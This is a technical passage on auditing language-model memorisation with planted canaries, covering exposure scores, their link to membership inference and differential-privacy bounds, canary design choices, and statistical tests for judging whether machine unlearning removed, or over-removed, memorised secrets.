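In the Enron table, a card number with an exposure of 36 and a social security number with an exposure of 13 have about the same implied rank. The social security number with an exposure of 22 is much closer to extraction than the card number at 36. Carlini and colleagues also found that a random sequence of words reached an exposure of 60 in a character-level model but was still not extractable. If the sequence consisted of eight words from the large vocabulary, about 2^84 sequences were at least as likely. The maximum exposure of a nine-digit number is only about 30.

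The ceiling may also reflect how many candidates the tester scored rather than how many exist. *Unmasking the Secret Code* ranks four-digit codes among all 10,000 possibilities, so the ceiling is 13.29. For models that also process images, it ranks a longer code against 19,999 random alternatives, so the ceiling is 14.29, although 2^43 codes are possible. A longer code at 14.29 and a four-digit code at 13.29 both rank first, and their values differ only because the lists have different lengths. The difference doesn't mean that the model memorised the longer code more strongly, and that code might not rank first among all 2^43.

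Kouam and colleagues face the same problem because each person in their data has a comparison set of a different size. They suggest dividing the rank by the size of the set, and argue that the result, unlike exposure, is comparable between people. But rank divided by set size is exactly 2 to the power of minus exposure, so the two measures contain the same information. An exposure of 5 means that the sequence is in the top 3% of its comparison set, whatever the size of the set. The size does affect the highest exposure that a sequence can reach, and how many guesses remain at a given exposure.

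Exposures from different candidate spaces can be compared as evidence against chance, as long as they are below their ceilings, but not as measures of how close a secret is to extraction. The gap between the exposure and the ceiling of the full space is more useful for that. A before-and-after comparison should use the same candidates both times.

### The link to membership inference and differential privacy

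An exposure test can also serve as a membership inference attack. Jagielski uses this to turn the median exposure of a group of canaries into a lower bound on epsilon, the parameter of differential privacy.

An attack can use the log-perplexity of the median canary as a threshold and classify every sequence that scores below it as training data. Its true positive rate, the share of canaries it classifies as training data, is one half, because half the canaries score below the median. Its false positive rate, the share of unseen reference sequences it classifies as training data, is 2^−M, where M is the median exposure. This follows from the definition of exposure in terms of a probability.

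Apart from its small allowance, differential privacy limits the ratio of the two rates to e^epsilon. Hence

e^epsilon ≥ (1/2) / 2^−M = 2^(M − 1)

**epsilon ≥ ln 2 × (M − 1)**

If the median exposure is 5, the attack identifies 50% of the canaries and wrongly flags 3.1% of the references. The ratio of these two rates is 16, so epsilon is at least ln 16, or about 2.8. At a median exposure of 1, which is the chance level, the bound is zero.

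This calculation treats the two rates as exact, but the tester has only estimated them from samples. A simple correction replaces the true positive rate with the lower end of its confidence interval and the false positive rate with the upper end. With two 95% intervals, the results for a median of about 5 are:

| Canaries | References | Uncorrected bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
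| 20 | 100 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

These intervals assume that the scores are independent, which is doubtful when all the canaries went into the same training run. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives a method that does not need this assumption. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains once, and then uses the scores to guess which canaries were included. Ignoring the small allowance, the paper proves that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to be high than if each guess were independently right with probability e^epsilon/(e^epsilon + 1). If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, setting this probability to 0.9 gives an epsilon of 2.2, but the valid 95% lower bound is only about 1.6.

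The choice of threshold can introduce another error. The median is convenient, but using the most exposed tenth of the canaries may give a higher bound if a few are especially well memorised. Trying several thresholds and reporting the best result can overstate the bound unless the tester corrects for the selection. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that many published audits had not made this correction. When they recalculated the bounds with valid methods, the results were 5% to 93% smaller. A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the threshold in advance, or by choosing it on one part of the data and calculating the bound on the rest.

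The bound on epsilon needs a further correction when canaries are repeated. Epsilon concerns a single training example, but testers often insert each canary several times to make memorisation easier to detect. Removing k copies can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(k × epsilon), so the tester must divide the bound by k. If each canary in the first row of the table had appeared ten times, the bound would fall from 2.2 to 0.22.

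Median exposure gives only a lower bound on epsilon. A high value can show that epsilon is large, but a low value cannot show that it is small, because a better attack might have separated the canaries from the references. The number of references also limits how high the bound can be. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* uses 256 references, so the median exposure can be at most 8 and the bound it gives at most about 4.9. Such a test could not show that a model's epsilon exceeds a guaranteed value of 8.

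Rearranged, the formula gives 1 + epsilon/ln 2 as the highest median exposure that a guarantee allows for canaries inserted once. An epsilon of 1 allows a median of up to 2.4. An epsilon of 8 allows up to 12.5, which for a four-digit code is less than one bit below complete memorisation. Actual exposures can be far lower than the guarantee allows. One of the differentially private models that Carlini and colleagues trained had an estimated exposure of 2.8 with an epsilon of a billion, which guarantees nothing in practice.

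## Designing the canaries and the training run

To test whether a model can forget a sequence, a tester must first get the model to memorise it under conditions that resemble the real risk. The wording and number of the canaries, how often and when they appear, and the choice of references can each change the measured exposure by several bits.

### Random strings or ordinary text

Carlini and colleagues recommend canaries that look nothing like the rest of the training data to approximate the worst case, and canaries that resemble it to approximate the average case. Ordinary text is harder to test because nobody can list every sentence that could equally well have replaced a given one.

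Some kinds of unusual text are much easier to memorise than others. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned ten models on a set of conversations (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset). Each canary was a piece of ordinary text followed by a very short secret, usually one token. The researchers measured how many canaries a membership inference attack detected at a false positive rate of 1%. A detected canary had to score better than about 99% of the held-out ones, which corresponds to an exposure of about 6.6 or more. These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters:

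| Secret | Canaries detected |
|---|---|
| Random token | 4.2% |
| Token that the model considers least likely | 7.2% |
| One of the rarest tokens in the data | 15.0% |
| Unlikely pair of tokens | 19.2% |
| New token added to the vocabulary | 49.6% |

The order varies between models. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the attack detected 44.2% of the random tokens but only 28.2% of the new ones. New tokens are also a poor choice for testing unlearning. A model stores a separate row of weights for each token, and Panda and colleagues point out that a developer can delete or reset the new rows with little effect on the model. Real secrets consist of tokens that the model needs for other text, so a developer can't remove them this way.

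Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that fall between random strings and ordinary text. They had a language model write the canaries at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common but usually leaves the text with some structure. They then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model on the Enron emails using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Canaries written at high temperatures were the easiest to detect, but the model most often reproduced the endings of those written at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5. Sequences of random tokens were weak canaries unless each appeared 30 times.

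Nobody can list the randomness space of such canaries, but the tester can estimate exposure by sampling references from the same prompt at the same temperature. With 3,000 held-out canaries, the number Mitchell and colleagues used, the estimate could not exceed 11.6 bits.

It is best to plant both random strings and ordinary text when testing unlearning. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, found that gradient ascent damaged a model far more when it removed ordinary sentences than when it removed random strings.

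### The format

Carlini and colleagues found that a canary's exact format rarely made much difference, but it can matter while memorisation is still incomplete. After ten epochs, the average exposure over ten models was 6.1 when they scored the digits alone, 7.1 when they also supplied the text before the digits, and 7.5 when they supplied the text on both sides. The average was 11.1 in models trained on a number with a dash between every two digits. A tester should therefore score each canary in the full context in which it appeared in training.

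The format also affects how the model splits a secret into tokens. *Unmasking the Secret Code* puts commas between the digits of its four-digit codes so that the digits of every code take up four tokens. Without the commas, some codes might split into more tokens than others, and their scores could differ for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

### When canaries share a format

Baluta and colleagues warn that using one format for all the canaries, though convenient, can make an unlearning method look better than it is. The model may learn to recognise the template and store something that all the canaries rely on. Making one canary less likely could then make the template less likely, and therefore the other canaries too.

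Part of this effect cancels out of exposure. When the random part comes last, the score of a canary or a reference is

score = −log2 P(format) − log2 P(value | format)

The first term is the same for every candidate. If gradient ascent makes "The random number is" a billion times less likely, every score rises by about 30 bits and the ranking stays the same. Anything the model has learned about the format that applies equally to all values, such as that nine digits follow, also leaves the ranking unchanged. Fixed text after the random part does not fully cancel, because its probability can depend on the value.

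Damage to a feature that only the memorised values rely on does not cancel. Suppose that twenty canaries share a format, and that the model recalls all of them through one internal feature that responds to the opening words. Suppose also that the opening words cost 5 bits, that an unseen value costs 40 bits on average with a standard deviation of 4, and that memorisation saves each canary 20 bits. Unlearning one canary might then have these effects on all twenty:

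| | Score of a typical canary | Mean score of references | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 25 | 45 | 21.7 |
| Opening words become 30 bits more costly | 55 | 75 | 21.7 |
| Shared feature also weakens, and the saving falls to 2 bits | 73 | 75 | 1.7 |

The references never benefited from the feature, so its loss does not affect their scores. All twenty canaries drop almost to chance level, although the method targeted only one. A real secret in a different context would not depend on this feature, so the result would provide little evidence about whether the method could remove that secret.

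Baluta and colleagues present this as a risk but do not measure its size. They avoid it by leaving out the template, so each of their canaries is ten random letters and digits with no shared wording. A model could still learn to recognise random strings in general. Leaving out the template also gives the tester no opening words to prompt with, and makes the canary less like a real secret, which usually has some text around it.

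Another solution is to give each canary its own context. In one experiment in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, each canary pairs a different invented customer name with a code. The canaries then share less wording for the model to rely on, and the probability of the context still cancels if the tester ranks the true code against other codes for the same customer.

A tester can also check for the problem directly by planting several canaries in each format and putting only some of them in the forget set. If the remaining canaries lose as much exposure as those in the forget set, but don't in a model retrained without the forget set, the unlearning method has damaged something the two groups share.

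Canaries that share a format also limit each other's probability. After the same opening words, the probabilities of all possible values sum to at most 1, so if the model has memorised 100 values equally well, each has a probability of at most 1/100 and a log-perplexity of at least 6.6 bits. If the tester counts the other planted values in the ranking, the 100 canaries will occupy ranks 1 to 100 and lose 5.2 bits of exposure on average. The tester can avoid this loss by leaving the other planted values out of the references.

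### The size of the randomness space

With a small randomness space, the tester can score every candidate. An exact test of 64 canaries with four-digit codes requires 640,000 scores, which is feasible even with a fairly large model. The disadvantage is that exposure has a low ceiling, 13.3 bits in this case. A canary that ranks first by a wide margin can lose most of that margin during unlearning without any change in its exposure.

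The number of references can cause the same problem. Baluta and colleagues compared their ten-character strings with 10,000 references, which also limits exposure to 13.3 bits, so exposure could not fully show how much more strongly the model had memorised the canaries it saw 100 times. In such cases the tester should also report the gap between the canary's log-perplexity and the references' average.

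Longer secrets are easier to detect. If memorisation lowers the loss by m bits per token, it lowers the loss on a secret of n tokens by n × m bits. If the losses on the tokens of unseen reference secrets vary independently, each with a standard deviation of s bits, their total has a standard deviation of √n × s. The gap between the canary and the references is then √n × m/s standard deviations, so making the secret four times as long doubles the gap. In experiments by Panda and colleagues, lengthening a random secret from one token to eight raised the detection rate from 4.4% to 24.8% in the smallest GPT-2 model, and from 42.8% to 55.6% in the largest.

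A canary with four to six digits is enough to test whether exposure has returned to chance level. To protect a particular kind of secret, such as card numbers, the canary should have the same length and structure as the real secrets, even though the tester will then have to sample reference sequences rather than score every possible one.

### The number of canaries

More canaries give a more precise average, but they also change what the model learns. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a text-and-image model, with a fixed group of canaries. They then repeated the run, keeping the original codes and positions but adding canaries that each appeared 8 or 16 times. Among the original canaries, median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for those that appeared once, and from 9.97 to the ceiling of 14.29 for those that appeared twice. One plausible explanation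 is that the model learned the general task of linking a code to its context from the frequent canaries, which made the rare ones easier to learn.

Interference between canaries can also make them harder to detect. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, studied audits in which each canary has a 50% chance of entering a single training run. If two canaries are similar, training on one also lowers the loss on the other, so a low loss doesn't show which of them was in the data. The researchers optimised 1,000 images as canaries and added a penalty for pairs with similar internal representations. The penalty reduced interference about tenfold and raised the detection rate from 11% to 31%, at a false positive rate of 5%. The models were small image classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to text.

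Interference complicates tests of unlearning because the retrained model has trained on fewer canaries than the original. The canaries in the retain set may have lower exposure in the retrained model simply because the others are missing. A fall in their exposure after unlearning is therefore not necessarily damage, and the tester should compare it with the fall in the retrained model.

A large set of canaries can also crowd out the real data. Panda and colleagues planted half of their 1,000 canaries, and the secrets made up only 0.0027% of the tokens in their dataset. Mitchell and colleagues planted 3,000 canaries ten times each, which replaced 6.4% of the training data. At the highest repetition count in the image experiments of *Unmasking the Secret Code*, canaries made up 46% of the training examples, which is far from ordinary training.

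### Repetitions

A canary that the model has not memorised already has chance-level exposure, so there is nothing to unlearn. If the canary appears too often, its exposure may reach the ceiling and hide partial forgetting. Testers therefore usually plant groups of canaries at different frequencies. Baluta and colleagues, for example, used three groups of 512 canaries, which appeared 1, 10 and 100 times.

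The number of copies needed depends heavily on the model and the amount of data:

| Training run | Copies of the canary | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese translation, 100,000 sentence pairs | 1 | about 10 |
| Same | 4 | complete memorisation |
| Smart Compose, about a billion sequences | 10,000 | about 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned to rewrite emails | 8 | 4 (median) |
| Same | 16 | 13.3 (ceiling) |

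The first three rows come from the 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues. The Smart Compose model was an LSTM with millions of parameters, trained on the emails of millions of users. Each canary had two fixed words at the start, two at the end, and one or three random words in between. Canaries that appeared about once in a billion sequences showed no sign of memorisation. The researchers attribute the low exposure values to the huge amount of data, since the model saw each canary less often than a model that trains on a small dataset for many epochs. Smart Compose reached an exposure of about 10 with 10,000 copies in a billion sequences, or one in 100,000. The translation model reached about the same exposure at that frequency, but the two models differ too much for this to be more than suggestive.

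Real secrets often appear only once or a few times, so a canary with 100 copies represents a text that many people have duplicated. The forget set must contain every copy of the canary, because any copy left out would still count as legitimate training data.

### Position in training

Carlini and colleagues turned off shuffling, so that a canary appeared at the same point in every epoch, and estimated its exposure after each batch (the group of examples the model processes before each weight update). Exposure jumped whenever the batch contained the canary and tended to fall over the following batches. It was about 3 after one epoch and 8 after three epochs.

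This suggests that a canary will have a higher exposure if it appears late in training, but that also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, learned to classify questions from bank customers. Each canary appeared eight times, in one part of the run only. Its median exposure at the end was:

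| Position of the eight copies | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, the model remembered late canaries best because it had less time to forget them. With a falling rate, the last updates were so small that the model hardly learned the late canaries. Spacing also mattered. With a falling rate, two copies placed 125 updates apart gave higher exposure in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than two copies placed 16 apart, even when the second copy came at about the same time.

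The simplest design is to spread the copies at random over the whole run and record the position of each one. If all the canaries come near the end, the test covers only recent memorisation, and a method that can reverse the last few hundred updates may not remove something learned much earlier.

### Secrets that the model can copy

Fine-tuning often uses pairs of inputs and answers, and computes the loss only on the answer. The input is then called masked context, which the model can read but is not trained to predict. This matters when a secret appears in both parts, for example when a customer's message contains a reference number and the answer repeats it.

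*Unmasking the Secret Code* compares training inputs that show the code with inputs that replace it with "[redacted]". The answer contains the code in both cases, and the code is hidden when the researchers measure exposure. The median exposures were:

| Model | Code visible in the training input | Code redacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 (ceiling) by 16 appearances |
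| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 (ceiling) at 4 appearances |

When the code is visible in the input, the model can reduce its loss to almost nothing by copying it, so it has little need to associate the code with the customer. The researchers confirmed this by putting a different code in the input. GPT-OSS-20B copied the new code every time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 91.2% of the time. Inputs that contained the code in an encoded form, such as binary, generally gave exposures between those for inputs with the code visible and those without it.

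If a canary's code is visible in the context during training, its exposure may be low after unlearning only because the model never memorised it. A tester can catch this mistake by measuring exposure before unlearning. Leaving the code visible during the measurement causes the opposite error, because a model that copies well will rank the code first whether or not it remembers it.

### Batch size, regularisation and private training

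Carlini and colleagues recommend planting canaries in a training run with exactly the same settings as the final model. Their 2019 experiments show why, although the models were small and are now out of date. They trained a word-level model many times on a 500 MB collection of Wikipedia articles, using different settings and a canary that appeared five times in the data. Exposure varied greatly, even among models of similar quality.

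Batch size had a large effect. The table shows the average exposure over ten models for each combination of batch size and network width (the number of units in the LSTM):

| Batch size | 50 units | 100 units | 200 units | 250 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 21.3 |
| 128 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 32.5 | 35.4 |
| 1,024 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 27.0 | 24.4 |

Models of the same width reached nearly the same loss, so larger batches increased memorisation without improving the model. The researchers conclude that memorisation grows with batch size, but in the two widest networks shown here it peaked at a batch size of 128. The peak values are fitted estimates above the exposure ceiling of 29.9, so part of the decline at larger batch sizes may only reflect a smaller margin between the canary and the other candidate numbers.

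Regularisation (techniques for reducing overtraining) made no measurable difference to exposure, even on the 5% sample of the Penn Treebank. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved the held-out loss but did not affect exposure. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not significantly reduce exposure at rates of up to 20%, and rates above 30% made the model worse. The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) also made no significant difference to exposure between models of equal accuracy.

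Differentially private training was the only defence that worked. It limits how much each example can contribute to an update and adds random noise. The six private models that used the RMSProp optimiser had exposures between 1.1 and 3.2, compared with 31.0 for the same optimiser without privacy. The best private model had a held-out loss of 1.26, compared with 1.17 for the ordinary model, and training took 10 to 100 times as long.

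Poorer learning alone does not explain the low exposures. A non-private model trained with plain gradient descent had a much worse loss of 1.86, but its exposure was still 9.5.

### The held-out references

The only difference between the references and the canaries must be that the model trained on the canaries. The safest method is to create one pool of sequences and choose at random which of them to plant. Panda and colleagues planted 500 out of 1,000, and Mitchell and colleagues 3,000 out of 6,000. The tester can check the split by scoring both groups with a model that has trained on neither, such as the model before fine-tuning. If the split is fair, the canaries should have a median exposure of about 1. The references must also stay out of any data used in the unlearning procedure.

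If every canary has its own context, comparing it with held-out canaries in other contexts adds noise, because some contexts are harder to predict than others. When Panda and colleagues trained and scored on the whole sequence instead of just the secret, the detection rate for new tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 49.6% to 13.2%, although the change in training may account for some of the fall. To reduce the noise, the tester can rank each canary against other values in the same context, or subtract the score the model gave the sequence before fine-tuning, as Mitchell and colleagues do.

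Good references are hardest to find for real data with no natural randomness space. Kouam and colleagues faced this problem with records of people's movements. A path through randomly chosen places would make no sense as a journey, so a model would assign a higher probability to a real person's path even if it had never been trained on it. They therefore sorted three-day records into 2,000 groups with similar movement patterns, trained on one record from each group, and used at least 100 others as its references. For a simple LSTM, the median exposures on three datasets were 4.19, 1.79 and 5.64.

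These values may overstate memorisation, because the record chosen for training was the most central one in its group. A typical path may be easier to predict than its neighbours even for a model that was not trained on it. Scoring the same records with a model trained on other people's data would measure this effect.

The researchers also tested short segments by comparing each with 300 altered versions, which reordered the places, substituted a segment from another day, or kept the person in one place. The true segments mostly ranked between 60% and 100% of the way down the list, an exposure of about 0.7 or less. Unseen segments should be spread evenly over the list, so this result suggests that the altered versions were easier to predict than real movement. Consistent with this, exposure was lower against versions that kept the person in one place than against reordered ones. With references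 like these, a segment could have low exposure even if the model had memorised it.

For comparison, Kouam and colleagues planted one random path in each model's training data and ranked it against 10,000 other random paths. The ranking is fair because all the paths come from the same distribution. But in some models the planted path had a much higher exposure than most real people's records, and in others it was near the bottom of their range. Some of this mismatch could be chance, since each model had only one planted path, but it is still a reason not to use a random canary to estimate how well a model has memorised ordinary records.

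## Testing a model before and after unlearning

A before-and-after test measures the exposure of the same canaries, against the same references, in three models: the original, the unlearned model, and a model retrained without the canaries that unlearning is meant to remove. Other canaries stay in the training data for all three models as a control.

### The procedure

1. Draw one pool of random sequences and divide it at random into forget canaries, control canaries and references. Plant both groups of canaries in the training data and keep the references out. If some canaries appear more often than others, make the split between forget and control random within each repetition count.
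2. Train the original model and compute the exposure of every canary. The forget canaries should be well above chance level.
3. Run the unlearning method on every copy of the forget canaries, and leave the control canaries in the retain set.
4. Compute every exposure again with the same references and the same surrounding text. New references would add their own sampling error to the measured change.
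5. Train a new model from scratch without the forget canaries and score it in the same way.
6. Compare the unlearned and retrained models on held-out text and on the tasks they have to perform.

The forget canaries alone cannot distinguish a successful result from a ruined model, which may rank all sequences more or less at random:

| Model | Forget canaries | Control canaries | General performance |
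|---|---|---|---|
| Original | high | high | normal |
| Retrained | chance level | usually high | normal |
| Successfully unlearned | chance level | as in the retrained model | as in the retrained model |
| Ruined | near chance level | near chance level | poor |

Retraining is usually the step that takes the most computation. To reduce the computation needed, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) added the test text only during fine-tuning in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning methods. They fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the forget and retain sets together, and another on the retain set alone. A tester can do the same with canaries, but the result then applies only to text that the model learned during fine-tuning.

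For random canaries, the tester already knows what exposures to expect from the retrained model, because a model cannot favour random values it was not trained on. Retraining is still a useful check on the experiment. If the forget canaries have exposures above chance level in the retrained model, a copy may have stayed in the training data, or the references may differ from the canaries in some way.

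The retrained model is also the standard for judging the control canaries' exposure, because removing some canaries can change how well a model memorises the rest. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, canaries repeated four times in GPT-OSS-20B's training data had a median exposure of 13.29, the ceiling, when the data also included canaries with other repetition counts, but only 3.36 when all the canaries appeared four times. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) describes how removing examples from a dataset can instead make a previously safe example vulnerable to membership inference.

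### Why the target is a distribution

The target is the exposure that the sequence would have in a model that never trained on it. This is usually above 0, because an exposure of 0 would mean that the model ranked the sequence last. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about classifiers. A retrained model may still classify some of the deleted examples correctly because it has learned from similar ones, and the unlearned model should then classify them correctly too. They call this goal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, so removing a canary is untraining in their terms.

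The right target score for unlearning can be well above zero, as results from Lee and colleagues show. They gave each model the opening of a deleted news article and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 58.4, and the retrained model, which had never seen the articles, still scored 20.8. Plain gradient ascent brought the score down to 0.

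After unlearning, the exposures of random canaries should match the whole distribution expected by chance, not just its median. If an unlearning method gave all 100 canaries an exposure of exactly 1, the median would be correct, but a model retrained without them would almost never produce that result.

The formal definition of unlearning also compares distributions. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues quote, two inequalities must hold for every set R of possible models:

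P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in R) + δ

P(unlearned model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in R) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the parameter used in differential privacy, and δ (delta) is the small allowance. Because the definition is two-sided, the test must check for canaries ranked unusually low as well as unusually high. Let R be the set of models that rank a given canary in the bottom 1%. Averaged over random canaries, a retrained model does this 1% of the time. If the unlearned model does it 90% of the time, the second inequality requires e^ε to be at least about 90, so ε is at least about 4.5. A method that left the canary in the top 1% equally often would give the same bound, so the two failures are equally serious under this definition.

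### Over-forgetting and how to detect it

Over-forgetting, which gradient ascent can easily cause, is also a privacy problem. If a method pushes a nine-digit number to last place among a billion candidates, the number's exposure is 0, but anyone who suspects over-forgetting can read the ranking from the bottom and find the number on the first guess.

Lee and colleagues found errors in both directions when they tested eight methods. They used a membership inference attack to compare deleted texts with unseen ones, and summarised it by the AUC, which here is the probability that a random deleted text looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen text. An AUC of 0.5 means that the attack cannot tell the two apart. Their privacy score is the percentage difference between the AUC for the unlearned model and the AUC for the retrained model, so a negative score means incomplete forgetting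 and a positive score means over-forgetting. These are some of the results on news articles:

| Model | Privacy score | Answers about retained articles (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set | −96.1 | 44.8 |

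The AUC for the retrained model was 0.47, so a score of 108.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. The model now gave the deleted articles such low probability that the attack could identify them almost perfectly. Plain gradient ascent came close to the target range of −5 to 5, but only by destroying the model, which could no longer answer any questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. It would have ranked best of these three methods on privacy alone.

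*Less is More* (2026) also penalises errors in both directions. It reports how far the AUC is above or below 0.5, and adds the score of Lee and colleagues when a retrained model is available.

Unlearning can also leave traces that do not show up in a ranking by loss. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could identify what a developer had removed from a model. They built 258 unlearned models and identified the removed items with up to 99% accuracy.

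Mou, Deepak and colleagues, in *FUMA*, another version of the same paper, describe the design. They started from LLaMA-2 7B, and in the main test they removed a single question and its answer from each model. Some of the facts concerned invented authors, which the model had learned during fine-tuning, and others concerned real public figures. The removal combined gradient ascent on the chosen pair with ordinary training on other data, typically for 600 epochs, and changed only a small set of added LoRA weights. The attacker received the unlearned model and five questions without answers, and had to pick the question that the developer had removed. The results for 101 models, with the five questions drawn from all topics, were:

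| Basis for the attacker's choice | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0% |
| Model's loss on the question | 19.8% |
| GPT-4's reading of the model's answers | 22.5% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the added weights relative to the other weights | 99.0% |

The gradient measures how much small changes in the weights would change the loss on a question. The researchers suggest that unlearning creates a sharp local bump in the loss around the removed question, making the gradient unusually large there. With 1,000 candidate questions, the best attack still identified the removed question 98% of the time. In 30 models with facts about real people, the attacker found the right question among 2,878 possibilities 90% of the time, without a shortlist.

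Stopping earlier did not solve the problem, because models with fewer than 600 epochs of unlearning tended to give the original answer. Further unlearning made the correct question stand out even more. The strongest attack, though, needs access to the weights and relies on the added weights being separate from the rest, so merging them into the model would probably remove much of this signal. Attacks that used only the model's outputs did little better than chance.

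Exposure tests also rely on the loss, so the failure of the loss-based attack suggests that they may fail too. But Mou and colleagues scored the question rather than the answer that the model was supposed to forget, and some questions are harder to predict than others. A canary test scores the secret itself against equivalent values, so it should be more sensitive to over-forgetting, although it still cannot detect a trace that appears only in the gradients.

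An attacker who kept a copy of the original model can learn more. When Mou and colleagues subtracted the original model's loss on each question, the attack was right 49.3% of the time. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) combined the outputs of the original and unlearned models in a membership attack that reached an AUC of 0.89. Even exact retraining would not prevent this comparison, because the old copy still contains the memorised sequence. A test against the retrained model therefore assumes that the attacker sees only the new model.

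### An example with 100 canaries

Suppose a tester unlearns 100 canaries and ranks each against the same 1,000 references. At chance level, the mean exposure is 1.44, with a standard error of 0.14 if the canaries are independent. For a retrained model, they are independent if the tester drew each one separately. Sampling error in the shared references raises the standard error to 0.15.

Three possible results are:

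| Mean exposure after unlearning | Distance from chance level | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | less than half a standard error above | consistent with chance |
| 2.6 | about 8 standard errors above | memorisation remains |
| 0.2 | about 9 standard errors below | over-forgetting |

A tester who simply looked for the lowest number would choose the third result, although it is slightly further from chance than the second.

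A mean close to 1.44 is not enough to pass, however. Suppose 10 canaries still have an exposure of 9.97, the highest value possible with 1,000 references, and the other 90 have an exposure of 0.5. The mean is

(10 × 9.97 + 90 × 0.5) / 100 = 1.45

This average is almost exactly the chance value, but only because the low values cancel out the high ones. Ten secrets still rank ahead of every reference, and the other 90 all rank at about 708 out of 1,001. Neither result would happen by chance.

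The median in this case is 0.5, well below the chance value of 1, so it reveals the problem. But it would not reveal ten remaining secrets if the other 90 canaries were at chance level. The median would then be about 1.17, within the normal range for 100 canaries.

Over-forgetting is harder to detect than incomplete forgetting, because exposure is logarithmic and varies by only one bit across the bottom half of the ranking. If ten canaries rank ahead of every reference and the other 90 are at chance level, the mean exposure rises from 1.44 to 2.30, about six standard errors. If the ten rank behind every reference, the mean falls only to 1.30, one standard error.

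A simple way to test for over-forgetting is to compute exposure a second time with the ranking reversed, so that the least likely sequence has rank 1. This reversed exposure has the same chance distribution as ordinary exposure, but high values indicate over-forgetting.

The tester can also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the ranks are spread evenly. The test measures the largest gap between the distribution of the ranks and a uniform distribution. It quickly detects a shift that affects most canaries, but it is less sensitive to a few extreme ones.

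The next table compares these measures in five invented cases. The values ignore sampling noise, and the last row gives approximate limits that a retrained model would exceed about 1% of the time.

| State of the 100 canaries | Mean exposure | Median exposure | Mean reversed exposure | Largest gap from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at chance level | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 10 ahead of every reference, 90 at 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.50 | 1.59 | 0.61 |
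| 10 ahead of every reference, 90 at chance level | 2.30 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 behind every reference, 90 at chance level | 1.30 | 0.85 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| All in the bottom tenth | 0.07 | 0.07 | 4.76 | 0.90 |
| **Limits** | **1.05 to 1.9** | **0.65 to 1.45** | **1.05 to 1.9** | **0.17** |

No single column detects all four failures. In the fourth row, ten canaries are plainly over-forgotten, but the mean, the median and the test for uniform ranks all stay within their limits.

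The most extreme canaries need a separate check. At chance level, the 100 canaries and 1,000 references are interchangeable, so the most likely of these 1,100 sequences is a canary with probability 100/1,100, or 9%. One canary ranked above every reference is therefore not alarming. The probability that the top two are both canaries is only 0.8%, and the probability that the top ten all are is about one in 40 billion. The same probabilities apply to the least likely sequences. For a single canary at the top to be significant at the 5% level, the tester would need at least 1,900 references.

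A reasonable rule for this design is that the unlearned model passes if

- the mean, median, mean reversed exposure and largest gap are all within the limits in the table,
- at most one canary ranks ahead of every reference and at most one ranks behind every reference, and
- the control canaries and general performance match those of the retrained model, within the variation between training runs.

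A retrained model would fail one of the first two conditions at most about 6% of the time. The tester should set the limits before seeing the results and publish the highest and lowest ranks along with the averages.

Reporting the results separately for each repetition count is also useful, because the model may forget the most strongly memorised canaries last. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) planted especially vulnerable examples in the forget set and, after unlearning, attacked only those examples, which revealed more leakage. The paper suggests that when a method processes examples in batches, the average update is too weak to remove the vulnerable ones.

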